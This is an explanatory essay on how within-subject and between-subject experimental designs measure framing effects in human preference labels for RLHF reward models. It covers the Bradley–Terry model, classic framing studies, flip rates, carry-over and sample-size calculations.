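# Within-subject and between-subject designs for human preference labels, and their sensitivity to framing

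## What is a preference label, and what does it mean to frame one?

A preference label is a recorded judgement that one output of an AI system is better than another, or a score from which such a judgement follows. AI companies and research groups collect these labels from annotators, people paid or asked to judge outputs, because nobody can write down a formula for a good reply. They use the labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce the kind of output people prefer.

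By 1981 psychologists had shown that changing only the wording of a question, and not the options, can shift people's choices. If annotators' choices shift in the same way, some of what a model learns as "what people prefer" comes from how the question was phrased. Two experimental designs can measure how much. In a within-subject design, each person answers under every wording. In a between-subject design, each person answers under only one wording, which the researcher assigns at random. Applying either design to preference labels takes some care, because collecting a label is already a small experiment in which a person compares two things.

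### From a choice to a score

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) is an early and unusually detailed account of how Anthropic collected preference labels. Crowdworkers typed a message to a language model, saw two replies, and picked the one to continue the conversation with. In the helpfulness task, they were told to pick the more helpful and honest reply. A conversation typically included about four such choices, and the first batch of data contained about 44,000 of them. Workers could also mark how strongly they preferred their pick. The researchers dropped the comparisons marked with the weakest preference and gave the rest equal weight, regardless of strength.

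*Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, describes it as normal practice to reduce graded answers to a single bit that records which reply was preferred. Annotators often answer on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with five points if ties are allowed or eight if they are not. In some projects, annotators or AI systems score each reply by itself, and the pairs are built afterwards, for instance by matching the top-scored reply with a randomly picked lower one. Both methods produce a prompt, a chosen reply and a rejected reply. "Chosen" means only that the reply ranked above the rejected one, so both may be wrong.

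The developers then train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a reply and gives the reply a score. To get from choices to scores they use a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies. If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so annotators should pick A about 73 times in 100. With equal scores the probability is one half, and with a difference of 3 it is about 0.95. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 0.73. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw reward score as an absolute utility. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since a player's rating is meaningful only in comparison with an opponent's.

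Training uses the same formula to fit the scores to the annotators' choices. For each labelled pair, the computer calculates the probability that the current scores give to the annotator's choice, then adjusts the reward model to make that choice more probable. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability. In the example above, it is 0.31 for a vote for A and 1.31 for a vote for B, so the less probable choice changes the scores more. If 73 of 100 annotators chose A, the best-fitting difference in scores is ln(73/27), or about 1. Few real pairs get a hundred votes, so the reward model has to combine information from similar pairs. Finally, developers train a second model, the one that people will talk to, to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. This optimises the second model for anything the scores have picked up from the labels.

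The score r depends on the prompt and the reply. It does not depend on the question the annotator read, the layout of the screen or what the annotator had judged a minute earlier. So the formula carries an assumption: the answer does not depend on how somebody asked for it. Disagreement is no problem, since 27 votes in 100 for the other reply count as chance, and there is plenty of disagreement to absorb. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of labels, where coin-tossing would give 50%. What the formula has no room for is a drop from 73 votes to 45 when the same kind of people judge the same two replies under a differently worded question. (An extended formula can include a term for the wording.)

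A reward model can predict choices well even if the assumption is false. The same paper compared the predicted probabilities with the workers' actual choices and found a very close match for reward models trained on helpfulness data alone. But the test choices came from the same interface and instruction as the training choices. A reward model could predict them perfectly and still be wrong about what those workers would have chosen if the question had been asked differently.

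*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied the formula to people's choices between short video clips. It explicitly treats the reward as a hidden factor that is supposed to explain the human's judgements, and the formula as an assumption about how it does so. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues break the assumption into three parts: each annotator has a preference, the task captures it, and combining the answers of annotators who disagree recovers the truth. Framing effects cast doubt on the second part, and perhaps on the first, if people make up their preference while reading the question. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that the standard picture is a fair approximation where one reply is clearly better, but they worry about judgements of values, harm and tone, where annotators may have no settled view to report.

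### The disease problem

The best-known demonstration of a framing effect comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes described by how many people would die. They were told that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, only 22% chose the first programme.

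If 200 of 600 people live, 400 die, so the certain option is the same in both versions. The gamble is also the same. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and tend to avoid risk when they think about gains and accept it when they think about losses. Counting survivors makes the outcomes look like gains, and counting the dead makes them look like losses.

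Tversky and Kahneman used "decision frame" to mean the chooser's conception of the options and outcomes, which depends partly on the wording and partly on the chooser's habits and norms. A narrower sense is more useful for preference labels, because researchers can control what appears on the screen but not how people conceive of the choice. In this sense, a frame is one way of presenting a choice, and different frames of the same choice differ in wording or display but not in substance. A framing effect is a change in judgements caused by a change of frame alone.

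It is sometimes debatable whether two wordings describe the same choice. A student who took "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200" was considering a better programme than one who read that 400 would die. Tversky and Kahneman's later paper, *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), counts two descriptions as the same problem if the person choosing would see them that way on reflection. Its principle of invariance states that different descriptions of the same problem should lead to the same preference. The paper adds that this principle is so basic that theories of choice usually assume it without stating it. The Bradley–Terry reward model also makes this assumption without stating it.

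Their 1986 paper also describes a study in which respondents, including experienced physicians and clinic patients, chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read the statistics as survival rates, and others read the same statistics as death rates. Of those who read survival rates, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read death rates. The shift was no smaller among the physicians than among the clinic patients. This is a reason not to assume that expert annotators are immune to framing, although choosing a cancer treatment is very different from comparing chatbot replies.

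### When a new wording is a new question

When an annotator must choose between two replies, "Which reply is better?" and "Which reply is worse?" are two frames for the same choice, because anyone who thinks A is better must think B is worse. The Bradley–Terry formula builds in this equivalence, since its probabilities for A and B always add up to one. The equivalence holds only when there are two replies, because with three, knowing which is worst doesn't determine which is best.

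Changing the question from "Which reply is more helpful?" to "Which reply is more accurate?" is a criterion change, not a change of frame, because the two questions are about different qualities. A warm, detailed reply with a wrong date in it can be more helpful than another reply but less accurate. In that case, an annotator's label should change with the question, and the two labels don't contradict each other.

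Real annotation projects often change the criterion and the frame together. Besides the helpfulness task, Bai and colleagues ran a second one in which crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and then picked the *more harmful* of two replies. Reward models trained mainly to judge one of the two qualities did much worse than chance on the other. This result can't be attributed to the switch from "better" to "worse" alone, because the criterion also changed from helpfulness to harm and the conversations were different, with workers now asking for things like help with a bank robbery. The most helpful answer to such a request is likely to be the most harmful one. To isolate the frame, a researcher would have to keep the pairs fixed and ask some annotators which reply is more harmful and others which is less harmful.

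A criterion can also change while its wording stays the same. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each annotator can be consistent, so asking the same person twice will not reveal that different annotators are answering different questions.

The same paper includes a borderline case. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, the researchers looked for pairs of prompts that the same annotator had rated and that meant the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of these pairs, the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override the boron controls of a nuclear reactor while ignoring its alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels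 while suppressing automatic shutdown. The researchers treated the two requests as equivalent. A careful annotator might see some difference between them, but surely not one of 100 points. Some of the gap may also have nothing to do with wording. In PRISM, another dataset they examined, one annotator rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

### Two things a person can see both of

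An annotation study can be "within-subject" in two senses. In the first, each annotator sees both outputs, which is true of every pairwise comparison because A and B are on the screen together. In the second, each annotator sees both frames. The disease problem was within-subject only in the first sense, since every student saw both programmes but only one description of them.

Joint evaluation means judging two or more outputs side by side, and separate evaluation means judging one without seeing the others. The choice between them can change the verdict. "Within-subject" and "between-subject" here describe whether each rater sees both frames or only one. With two replies and two frames, the "better" and "worse" questions, there are four possible studies, because either type of evaluation can be combined with either design.

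| | One person sees both frames (within-subject) | One person sees one frame (between-subject) |
|---|---|---|
| Both replies on screen (joint evaluation) | Picks the better of A and B, and at another time the worse | Picks the better of A and B, or picks the worse |
| One reply on screen (separate evaluation) | Scores a reply for how good it is, and at another time for how bad | Scores a reply for how good it is, or for how bad |

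The disease problem belongs in the top right cell. The PluriHarms analysis is closer to the bottom left, except that the prompts were reworded rather than the question.

Joint evaluation removes the effect of an annotator's harshness, because a harsh annotator is harsh on both replies and the harshness cancels out in the comparison. It does not remove the effect of wording on pairwise labels. Although the annotator judges both replies under the same wording, that wording can favour one reply over the other and so affect the comparison.

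### A reply with strengths and flaws

The framing of the question should affect some pairs of replies more than others. Suppose a user asks whether to repair an old boiler or replace it. Reply A works through the costs with figures and lists good questions for the installer, but it gets a subsidy rule wrong and is twice as long as necessary. Reply B is sensible but general, with no serious mistakes and nothing memorable. Some annotators must say which reply is better, and others must say which is worse. Reply A has most of the merits and most of the faults, so it could be chosen in both cases if the first group looks for merits and the second looks for faults.

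*Choosing versus rejecting* (Shafir, 1993) explained this pattern by arguing that strengths count for more when people choose and weaknesses count for more when they reject. In its custody problem, people read about two divorced parents. One was average in every respect, while the other had a very close relationship with the child and an above-average income, but also minor health problems and a lot of work-related travel. Of those asked which parent to award custody to, 64% named the second parent, and of those asked which parent to deny custody, 55% named the same one. These figures add up to 119%, but they would add up to 100% if people treated denying custody to one parent as equivalent to awarding it to the other.

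FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, an entry in a record of replication attempts, lists two failures to replicate this finding. Many Labs 2, a large multi-country project, found a small effect in the opposite direction, and a 2021 study by Chandrashekar and colleagues with 1,026 participants found no consistent support. Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, reply that the descriptions had become dated. When they asked people to rate each attribute, the supposedly neutral parent's "average working hours" and "relatively stable social life" were rated as clearly positive, which removed the original contrast. They wrote new descriptions to restore it, and 71% awarded custody to the mixed parent while 57% of a separate group denied it to the same parent, a total of 128%. A second new version kept the original description of the mixed parent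 and gave a total of 119%, the same as in the original study.

Both new studies were preregistered and had over 500 participants each, which gives their results some weight. But one of the researchers also reported the original finding, and they chose the attributes to produce the contrast. The fairest reading is probably that the effect is real for pairs with the right mix of attributes but shouldn't be expected in a random pair. Annotators compare replies written by language models, and no one has used a pilot survey to adjust the merits and faults of those replies.

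If replies A and B behaved like the parents in the first new version, the Bradley–Terry formula would score A about 0.9 higher than B from the "better" answers and about 0.3 lower from the "worse" answers. The reward model would rank the same two texts in opposite orders, depending on which question the annotators were asked.

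## How does each design measure a framing effect?

Suppose 100 annotators pick the better of the two replies about the boiler, and 65 of them pick A, the detailed but flawed one. Another 100 annotators pick the worse reply, and 65 of them also pick A, which leaves 35 who prefer A. The share who prefer A is therefore 65% under "better" and 35% under "worse", so the framing effect is 30 percentage points.

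A between-subject study yields these two shares. Because the study assigns questions to annotators at random, the groups should otherwise differ only by chance, and the difference between their shares estimates how far the wording moves annotators on average. A within-subject study also yields two shares, but it records each person's choice under both wordings, so it can measure the flip rate, which is the share of people whose choice changes. The two shares alone don't determine the flip rate. These shares differ by 30 percentage points, but they are compatible with any flip rate from 30% to 100%.

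### How many people changed their choice?

An annotator can answer the two questions in four ways. The table gives three populations of 100 annotators that all produce shares of 65% and 35%.

| | A under both | A under "better" only | A under "worse" only | B under both | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest flips | 35 | 30 | 0 | 35 | 30% |
| Unrelated answers | 22.75 | 42.25 | 12.25 | 22.75 | 54.5% |
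| Most flips | 0 | 65 | 35 | 0 | 100% |

To derive the limits on the flip rate, let b be the share of people who prefer A only under "better", and c the share who prefer A only under "worse". People who prefer A under both wordings count towards both group shares and cancel out of the difference, so b − c = 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. The flip rate is b + c = 0.30 + 2c, so it is at least 0.30, when c is zero. Since c is part of the 35% who prefer A under "worse", it can be at most 0.35, in which case b is 0.65 and the flip rate is 1.

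The flip rate is the share of people who would change their choice if the framing changed. If shares p and q choose the same option under the two framings, the flip rate is at least |p − q| and at most the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, the shares were 72% and 22%, so between 50% and 94% of students would have changed their choice. If both shares are 50%, the limits are 0% and 100%, so a between-subject study that finds no framing effect can't rule out that everyone would have changed their choice, half of them in each direction.

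The difference between these populations matters a lot for training a model, because 70% of annotators in the top row keep the same preference under both wordings, and none in the bottom row do.

Psychologists have also argued over whether a shift in a group's choices shows that individuals switched. Tversky and Kahneman's account predicts that the same person will switch to the gamble when gains become losses. Hershey and Schoemaker objected in 1980 that a majority can reverse without many individuals reversing, and they found weaker support for the prediction when the same people made both choices. Budescu and Weiss also collected both choices from each person, and reported clearer support in 1987. Within-subject data are a direct test of the prediction, but they did not settle the dispute.

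List (2025), in *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, illustrates the extra information from a within-subject design with prices from a sports-card market, where dealers who did not know about the experiment quoted prices to male and female buyers. In his example of six dealers, the average price is $1.67 higher for women than for men if only each dealer's first price is used. Both prices from every dealer give a gap of $10, and also show that three dealers asked more from the woman, two asked the same and one asked less. The average alone would not distinguish this market from one in which all six dealers added $10.

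### People also flip when nothing changes

List treats the difference between a dealer's two prices as the effect of the buyer's sex on that dealer. This is right only if the dealer would have quoted the same price to two buyers of the same sex, but the dealer who asked $5 less from the woman might have quoted two men prices $5 apart. Annotators don't always answer the same question the same way either. An annotator who finds two replies about equally good may pick A on Monday and B on Tuesday.

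A flip rate between frames means little without a baseline, which is the flip rate when the same frame appears twice. Suppose an annotator prefers A with probability p under "better" and q under "worse", and each answer is an independent random draw. The probability of a flip between the frames is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The probability of a flip when the same frame is repeated is 2p(1 − p) for "better" and 2q(1 − q) for "worse". Subtracting the average of these two baselines from the flip rate between frames leaves (p − q)², the square of that annotator's shift.

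If every annotator in the middle row of the table has a 65% chance of preferring A under "better" and a 35% chance under "worse", 54.5% flip when the wording changes. But 45.5% would flip even if the wording stayed the same, so the excess is only 9 points, or 0.3². In the top row, if the annotators are perfectly steady, nobody flips under an unchanged question and the excess is the full 30 points. The group shares are identical in both rows, but the excess distinguishes a minority who reverse completely from a whole group who each shift slightly.

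To measure the baseline, which is how often annotators change their preference when the question is repeated unchanged, a researcher can randomly assign them to four sequences: "better" then "worse", "worse" then "better", "better" twice, and "worse" twice. Political scientists face the same problem in surveys that ask people to choose between two profiles, such as candidates for office. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) repeat a choice with the profiles in reverse order and examine how consistently each respondent answers. In a study of wording, if the replies switch sides on screen only when the question is repeated unchanged, the baseline will include changes in preference caused by position.

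Memory is a harder problem. People may recognise a pair more easily when the question is also the same, and repeat their earlier answer. This would make the baseline too low and the excess too high. Using the same delay and number of intervening pairs in all four sequences reduces this difference but can't remove it entirely.

### How many people does each design need?

The usual argument for within-subject designs is precision. If each answer is scored 1 when the annotator prefers A and 0 otherwise, the variance of a single answer is σ² = p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers scored 1. This variance is 0.25 when p is one half.

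In a between-subject study of N people, each group has N/2 members, so the variance of each group's share is σ² divided by N/2, or 2σ²/N. The groups are independent, and the variance of the difference between them is the sum of the two:

Between-subject variance = 4σ²/N

In a within-subject study, each of the N people supplies both answers, and the estimate is the average difference between them. The variance of one person's difference is σ² + σ² minus twice the covariance of the two answers. If the correlation between the answers is ρ, the covariance is ρσ². Averaging over N people gives:

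Within-subject variance = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/N

A positive correlation between a person's two answers helps because some differences between people, such as a general liking for detailed replies, affect both answers and cancel out when the researcher subtracts one from the other.

Suppose a researcher wants to detect a 10-percentage-point effect with shares near 50%, using a 5% significance level and 80% power (the chance of detecting the effect if it exists). The effect must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times its standard error, so the standard error must be 0.1/2.8 = 0.0357, which corresponds to a variance of about 0.001276. The variance in the between-subject design is 4 × 0.25/N, so that design needs 784 people. With ρ = 0.5, the variance in the within-subject design is 2 × 0.25 × 0.5/N, so it needs 196 people.

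The within-subject design's advantage is slightly smaller than this comparison suggests, because those 196 people give two answers each, or 392 in total. If annotators are scarce, the relevant saving is in people, and the design needs a quarter as many. If the project pays per answer, the design halves the cost.

It also depends on ρ, which is related to the flip rate. A person's difference is plus or minus one if they flip and zero if they don't, so the average squared difference is the flip rate. The variance of the difference is therefore the flip rate minus the square of the framing effect. In the example, the variance is 0.25 and the squared effect is 0.01, so assuming a correlation of 0.5 means assuming that about 26% of annotators flip. If about half of them flip, ρ is near zero, and the within-subject study needs 392 people and 784 answers, the same number of answers as the between-subject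 study.

List cites simulations in which between-subject designs sometimes need four to eight times as many people, which by these formulas corresponds to correlations of 0.5 to 0.75. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, calculated a quantity close to ρ for 30 outcomes from published survey experiments and found a median of only 0.27. At that correlation, the within-subject study of a 10-point effect needs about 286 people, still far fewer than the 784 needed for the between-subject study. But researchers who assume a correlation of 0.5 without running a pilot may recruit too few annotators.

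### What the first answer does to the second

The formulas assume that answering one question doesn't change the answer to the other. This assumption fails when there is carry-over, which means that an earlier answer or condition influences a later answer. For example, an annotator who has just looked for the worse reply will still remember the faults they found when asked which reply is better.

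Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, sorts such influences into three types. Practice makes people better at a task whatever the condition. Sensitisation makes people notice what varies between conditions and respond to it more strongly, or act on a theory about what the researcher wants. Carry-over, in Greenwald's narrower sense, is what remains of an earlier condition during the next measurement, like traces of one drug during the test of another. The counterparts in annotation are that annotators get faster and more tired (practice), notice that the question has changed (sensitisation), and go on looking for faults (carry-over).

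In 1973, the psychologist E. C. Poulton warned of what he called range effects in within-subject designs, where the other conditions a person has seen change their response to the current one. For example, a cramped display may bother an annotator only after they have used a roomy one. Poulton concluded that researchers should normally avoid within-subject designs, or back them up with between-subject results.

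Greenwald accepted that range effects exist but denied that the between-subject result is automatically the true one, because a single condition is also a context. In a reaction-time experiment, for example, people who get a random mixture of waiting periods build up expectations that affect their speed. But people who always get the same wait also come to expect it, and this affects their speed too. Greenwald judged a design by whether its context resembles the setting where the researcher wants to apply the results.

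The between-subject design usually suits preference labels better because it is closer to how annotators work. An annotator who works under one instruction for a whole project sees hundreds of pairs and no other wording. If that makes people habitually look for faults, the habit will affect their labels, so a study should include it. A project that switches annotators between instructions every hour is closer to a within-subject study.

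### What randomising the order can and can't cure

Suppose everyone answers the "better" question first and the "worse" question second, and annotators grow tired of long replies during the session. A is the longer reply, so the share preferring it falls by 10 points. The researcher would see 65% for "better" and 25% for "worse", and report a 40-point framing effect when the real one is 30.

The standard remedy is to give half the annotators one order and half the other. The table shows the results under four assumptions about the second answer. In all four, the first answers are 65% for "better" and 35% for "worse". "Pooled" is the average of the effects in the first and second answers.

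| What happens to second answers | Share preferring A in second answers ("better" / "worse") | Effect in second answers | Pooled effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% / 35% | 30 points | 30 points |
| Fatigue lowers A by 10 points in both orders | 55% / 25% | 30 points | 30 points |
| People try to stay consistent with their first answer | 55% / 45% | 10 points | 20 points |
| Fault-finding persists after "worse", nothing persists after "better" | 45% / 35% | 10 points | 20 points |

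Random order fixes the fatigue problem, because fatigue then lowers both shares equally, but it doesn't fix the other two. In the consistency row, people who began with "worse" are less favourable to A when they reach "better", and people who began with "better" are more favourable to A when they reach "worse". The two shares move towards each other, and averaging over the orders leaves half of this distortion. Greenwald described balancing the order as "only partially adequate" for the situation in the last row, where one condition affects later answers and the other does not.

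In Liu and Zhang's general rule, the pooled estimate equals the true effect plus half the carry-over gap, which is the effect in second answers minus the effect in first answers. In the consistency row, this gives 30 + ½(−20) = 20. Carry-over does not bias the pooled estimate if it is equally strong in both orders. This is a weaker assumption than no carry-over at all, and easier to defend.

The weaker requirement is enough to estimate the framing effect but not the flip rate. Annotators who try to be consistent flip less often than they otherwise would, whichever question comes first. Fatigue can add flips by making people who would have preferred A both times prefer A and then B. Averaging over orders removes neither bias, because each flip involves a second answer and there is no uncontaminated second answer to compare it with.

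The groups should also be the same size, or the analysis must allow for the imbalance. If twice as many people in the fatigue row start with "better", a simple average of everyone's differences gives 33 points instead of 30. Liu and Zhang recommend a regression that estimates the effect separately for first and second answers, then averages the two estimates.

### Analysing first answers only

An annotator's first answer in a within-subject study is free of carryover, provided the annotator doesn't know what is coming. If the order of the framings was randomized, the first answers alone form a complete between-subject study, which a researcher can always use if carryover affects the later answers.

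Using only the first answers reduces precision. A sample of 196 people gives 80% power when both answers count, but the first answers alone have a standard error of about 7 points and less than a 30% chance of detecting a 10-point effect. They also provide no information about flips.

A common compromise is to test whether the effect differs between first and second answers (a carry-over gap) and to pool the data if the test finds no significant difference. Liu and Zhang argue convincingly that this is a mistake. They reanalysed a study in which 453 Americans gave their views on spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor", using a three-point scale. The study had 80% power to detect a wording effect of 0.20 points, but a carry-over gap had to be at least 0.34 points to be detected with the same power. When Liu and Zhang subtracted 0.20 points from the second answers of everyone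 who had begun with "welfare", the test still found no significant gap.

Using the test result to choose the analysis also makes the reported uncertainty wrong. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true effect in 95% of studies, but in simulations based on the welfare study, the intervals from this procedure contained it 92% of the time with no carry-over gap and 43% of the time with a gap of 0.19 points.

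Instead, Liu and Zhang suggest calculating how large a carry-over gap would make a significant result non-significant. If the ratio of the pooled estimate to its standard error is t, that gap is 2(1 − 1.96/|t|) times the estimate. For example, if the 196-person study finds exactly the 10-point effect it was designed to detect, t is 2.8, and a gap of 6 points in the direction of the effect would make the result non-significant. In the eight papers to which Liu and Zhang applied the method, the gap averaged about 35% of the estimated effect, ignoring its direction, which would be 3.5 points here. In two of those papers it averaged about 70%, or 7 points here. A within-subject study with only just enough people to reach significance is therefore vulnerable to carry-over, but most of the published results they examined had much larger values of t and could withstand a bigger gap.

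### How large is the problem in practice?

*Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021), the source of the welfare data, compared the designs in six survey experiments. Repeated questions tended to give the same effects as the usual between-subject design, with much better precision. In Liu and Zhang's reanalysis of the welfare study, the estimated effect was −0.289 (standard error 0.070) using first answers alone and −0.278 (standard error 0.033) using both answers. Matching the second estimate's precision with first answers alone would take about four and a half times as many people.

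This is encouraging, but that study was the only one of the six that was within-subject in the sense used here. In the other five, each person answered the same question before and after reading one version of some information.

*Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reports a much larger test, with 13,163 American adults. The study repeated six experiments in three separate samples, and three of the six were within-subject. Effects were consistently a little smaller when people answered more than once. A later version, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, reaches the same conclusion. Liu and Zhang put the average reduction at roughly 20%. Jordan and colleagues still recommend repeated questions for most purposes, because the gain in precision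 outweighs a small bias.

Which design is more accurate depends on the size of the study. If the within-subject design shrinks a 10-point effect by 20%, its estimate is 2 points too low on average. With ρ = 0.5 and 196 people, its typical error, counting both bias and chance, is about 4 points, compared with 7 for a between-subject study of the same size. Adding people reduces the chance error but not the bias, so the two designs are equally accurate at about 1,900 people, and beyond that the between-subject design is better. For a 30-point effect, the bias is three times as large and the designs are equally accurate at only about 190 people. A large annotation project could easily exceed either number.

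Carry-over can also make effects larger. *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* tests whether people anchor on their first opinion, which would make effects smaller, or use the second question to revise it, which would make them larger. Two survey experiments supported the prediction of larger effects. Researchers therefore can't correct a within-subject estimate just by adding 20%.

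Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn (2012), in *Experimental methods*, compared experiments from economics and psychology that used either or both designs, and also found that the designs only sometimes agree. List describes an experiment by Gneezy in which they appear to disagree. People judged a car salesman who lied about a fault that would cost the buyer either $250 or $1,000 to repair. Of those who read only the $250 version, 36% called the lie very unfair, compared with 18% of those who read both versions. List calls the difference dramatic, but each design had only 50 participants. If those who read one version were divided equally between the two costs, the comparison is between 9 people out of 25 and 9 out of 50, a gap that could well be due to chance.

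More generally, these results should be applied to framing with caution because many of the questions differed in substance. Respondents can reasonably give different answers about a $250 loss and a $1,000 loss. The same is true of two of the three within-subject experiments that Jordan and colleagues repeated, which compared affirmative action for women with affirmative action for racial minorities, and a methadone clinic a quarter of a mile away with one two miles away. "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor" are closer to being two frames, although some respondents may think of different programmes. An annotator who calls A both better and worse contradicts themselves, and the wish to avoid this may create a much stronger pull towards consistency.

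### Keeping the two frames apart

List classifies within-subject designs by how well they satisfy three assumptions that a between-subject study doesn't need. The assumptions are that everyone stays until the end, that nothing relevant except the condition changes between measurements, and that the effect of one condition doesn't persist into the next. An *overt* design presents the conditions in quick succession, as in the car salesman study, and is most likely to violate the third assumption. An *epochal* design separates them by a long time, which lets earlier effects fade but gives people time to leave or change their views. In a *stealth* design, people don't notice that anyone is comparing conditions. List recommends a stealth design whenever possible, and otherwise great care before choosing any within-subject design.

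List's epochal example illustrates the risk of a long gap between measurements. In an experiment with real payments, customers of a grocery delivery service were willing to pay about €16 per tonne to offset carbon emissions. In a survey of the same customer base 10 to 11 months later, which asked about hypothetical payments, the average was €200. The passage of time is only one of several possible explanations for the difference. The sports-card study is List's example of stealth. He notes that the order of the buyers made no observable difference, though Liu and Zhang's results suggest that such a test is weak evidence. A better reason to trust the design is that the dealers met hundreds of customers a day and had no reason to connect two of them.

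Asking annotators "Which is better?" and then "Which is worse?" about a pair still on the screen is an overt design. Showing them the pair again a month later is an epochal design, and they may have received new guidelines in the meantime. A design can come close to stealth when annotators work through long batches, because a pair can reappear after a few hundred others. Annotators might not notice a small change of layout. They will notice a change in the question, since they have to read it to answer it, but they may not remember having seen the pair.

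In an intermediate design, each annotator sees both frames but never the same pair twice. With 200 pairs, for example, half of the annotators judge pairs 1 to 100 under "better" and pairs 101 to 200 under "worse", and the other half do the reverse. Every pair is then judged under both frames, but by different people. Greenwald describes the same arrangement for a study of persuasion, in which one group reads two messages, one attributed to a trustworthy source and the other to an untrustworthy one, and a second group reads the same messages with the sources swapped.

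This design removes the temptation to repeat or contradict an earlier answer about the same replies. It gives the framing effect for each pair and on average. With enough pairs, it can also show tendencies in individual annotators, such as favouring the longer reply more under "better" than under "worse". The analysis must account for which pairs went with which frame. Otherwise, differences between the two sets of pairs count as random noise. Pollatsek and Well (1995) warn in *On the use of counterbalanced designs in cognitive research* that researchers who ignore the balancing in such designs lose statistical power.

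The intermediate design can't measure the flip rate for a pair, because nobody judges the same pair under both frames. For the boiler replies it would give 65% and 35%, and the flip rate could still be anywhere from 30% to 100%. Its gain in precision may also be small. An annotator's opinion of one pair predicts little about their opinion of another, so ρ will be close to zero unless A and B mean the same thing throughout, for example if A is always the longer reply. The instruction can still carry over, too. Someone who has looked for the worse reply in a hundred pairs may keep looking for faults in the next hundred, even though every reply is new.

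## Do people notice and correct the effect when they see both frames?

Someone who reads that 200 of 600 people will be saved, and a few minutes later that 400 of the 600 will die, may notice that only the wording has changed. If people notice and give the same answer both times, a within-subject study will find a smaller framing effect than exists among people who read only one description. Lambdin and Shaffer (2009), in *Are within-subjects designs transparent?*, give this worry as one of the main reasons judgement researchers avoid within-subject designs, and they list Tversky and Kahneman among those who have argued for it.

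In Tversky and Kahneman's 1986 account, people follow a principle such as invariance when they can see that it applies, and often break it when they can't. Participants in a within-subject study can notice that their own answers conflict and reconcile them, which isn't possible in a between-subject study because each person sees only one frame.

### What "transparent" can mean

Critics who call a design transparent may mean that participants guess the hypothesis, that they see the two versions are equivalent, or that they want their answers to look consistent. These do not always occur together, as the two replies about the boiler show.

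An annotator who picks A as the better reply and is then asked which reply is worse may guess that the researcher is testing the wording. If the guess changes their answer, that is a demand effect, a change caused by participants' guesses about what the researcher expects. It can go in either direction. An annotator who thinks the wording is supposed to matter may oblige by naming A again, while one who thinks a good annotator shouldn't be swayed may name B.

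Annotators can notice that the two frames are equivalent without guessing the researcher's aims. Most people can see that picking the better of two replies also determines which is worse. An annotator who sees this knows that the two answers should be consistent, but not which one to change if they conflict.

An annotator who wants to be consistent needs even less, just a memory of the first answer and a sense that the second question is much the same. If they remember picking A, they may name B as the worse reply without rereading either. The two answers then agree, but any effect of the wording on the first answer carries over to the second.

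### Few people guess the hypothesis

To test directly whether people guess a study's purpose, Lambdin and Shaffer gave 72 psychology students both versions of three problems and asked after each problem what the researcher was trying to find out. Two were the disease problem and the original wording of the custody problem. In the other, from Tversky and Kahneman's 1986 paper, people choose between lotteries in which they draw a marble from a box. A table shows the percentage of marbles of each colour and what each colour pays.

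| | White | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90%: $0 | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $30 | 1%: lose $15 | 2%: lose $15 |
| B | 90%: $0 | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $45 | 1%: lose $10 | 2%: lose $15 |
| C | 90%: $0 | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $30 | none | 3%: lose $15 |
| D | 90%: $0 | 7%: win $45 | 1%: lose $10 | none | 2%: lose $15 |

People choose between A and B, and also between C and D. B is at least as good as A for every colour, and better for green and blue. C is A with the two colours that lose $15 merged into one, and D is B with the two colours that win $45 merged into one, so D is better than C. But a green marble wins $30 in C and loses $10 in D, which makes C look better to anyone who compares them colour by colour.

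Of the 72 students, 32% identified the hypothesis for the disease problem, 7% for the custody problem and 3% for the marbles problem. The marking was lenient. For the custody problem, students only had to mention that the phrasing might affect the results. They had also just been given a short lesson on what a hypothesis is and knew they would have to guess it, so people who are simply answering questions would presumably do worse. The students were able to do this kind of task, since 88% guessed correctly in a warm-up problem about whether people are more likely to buy a raffle ticket from a man who has just given them a free drink.

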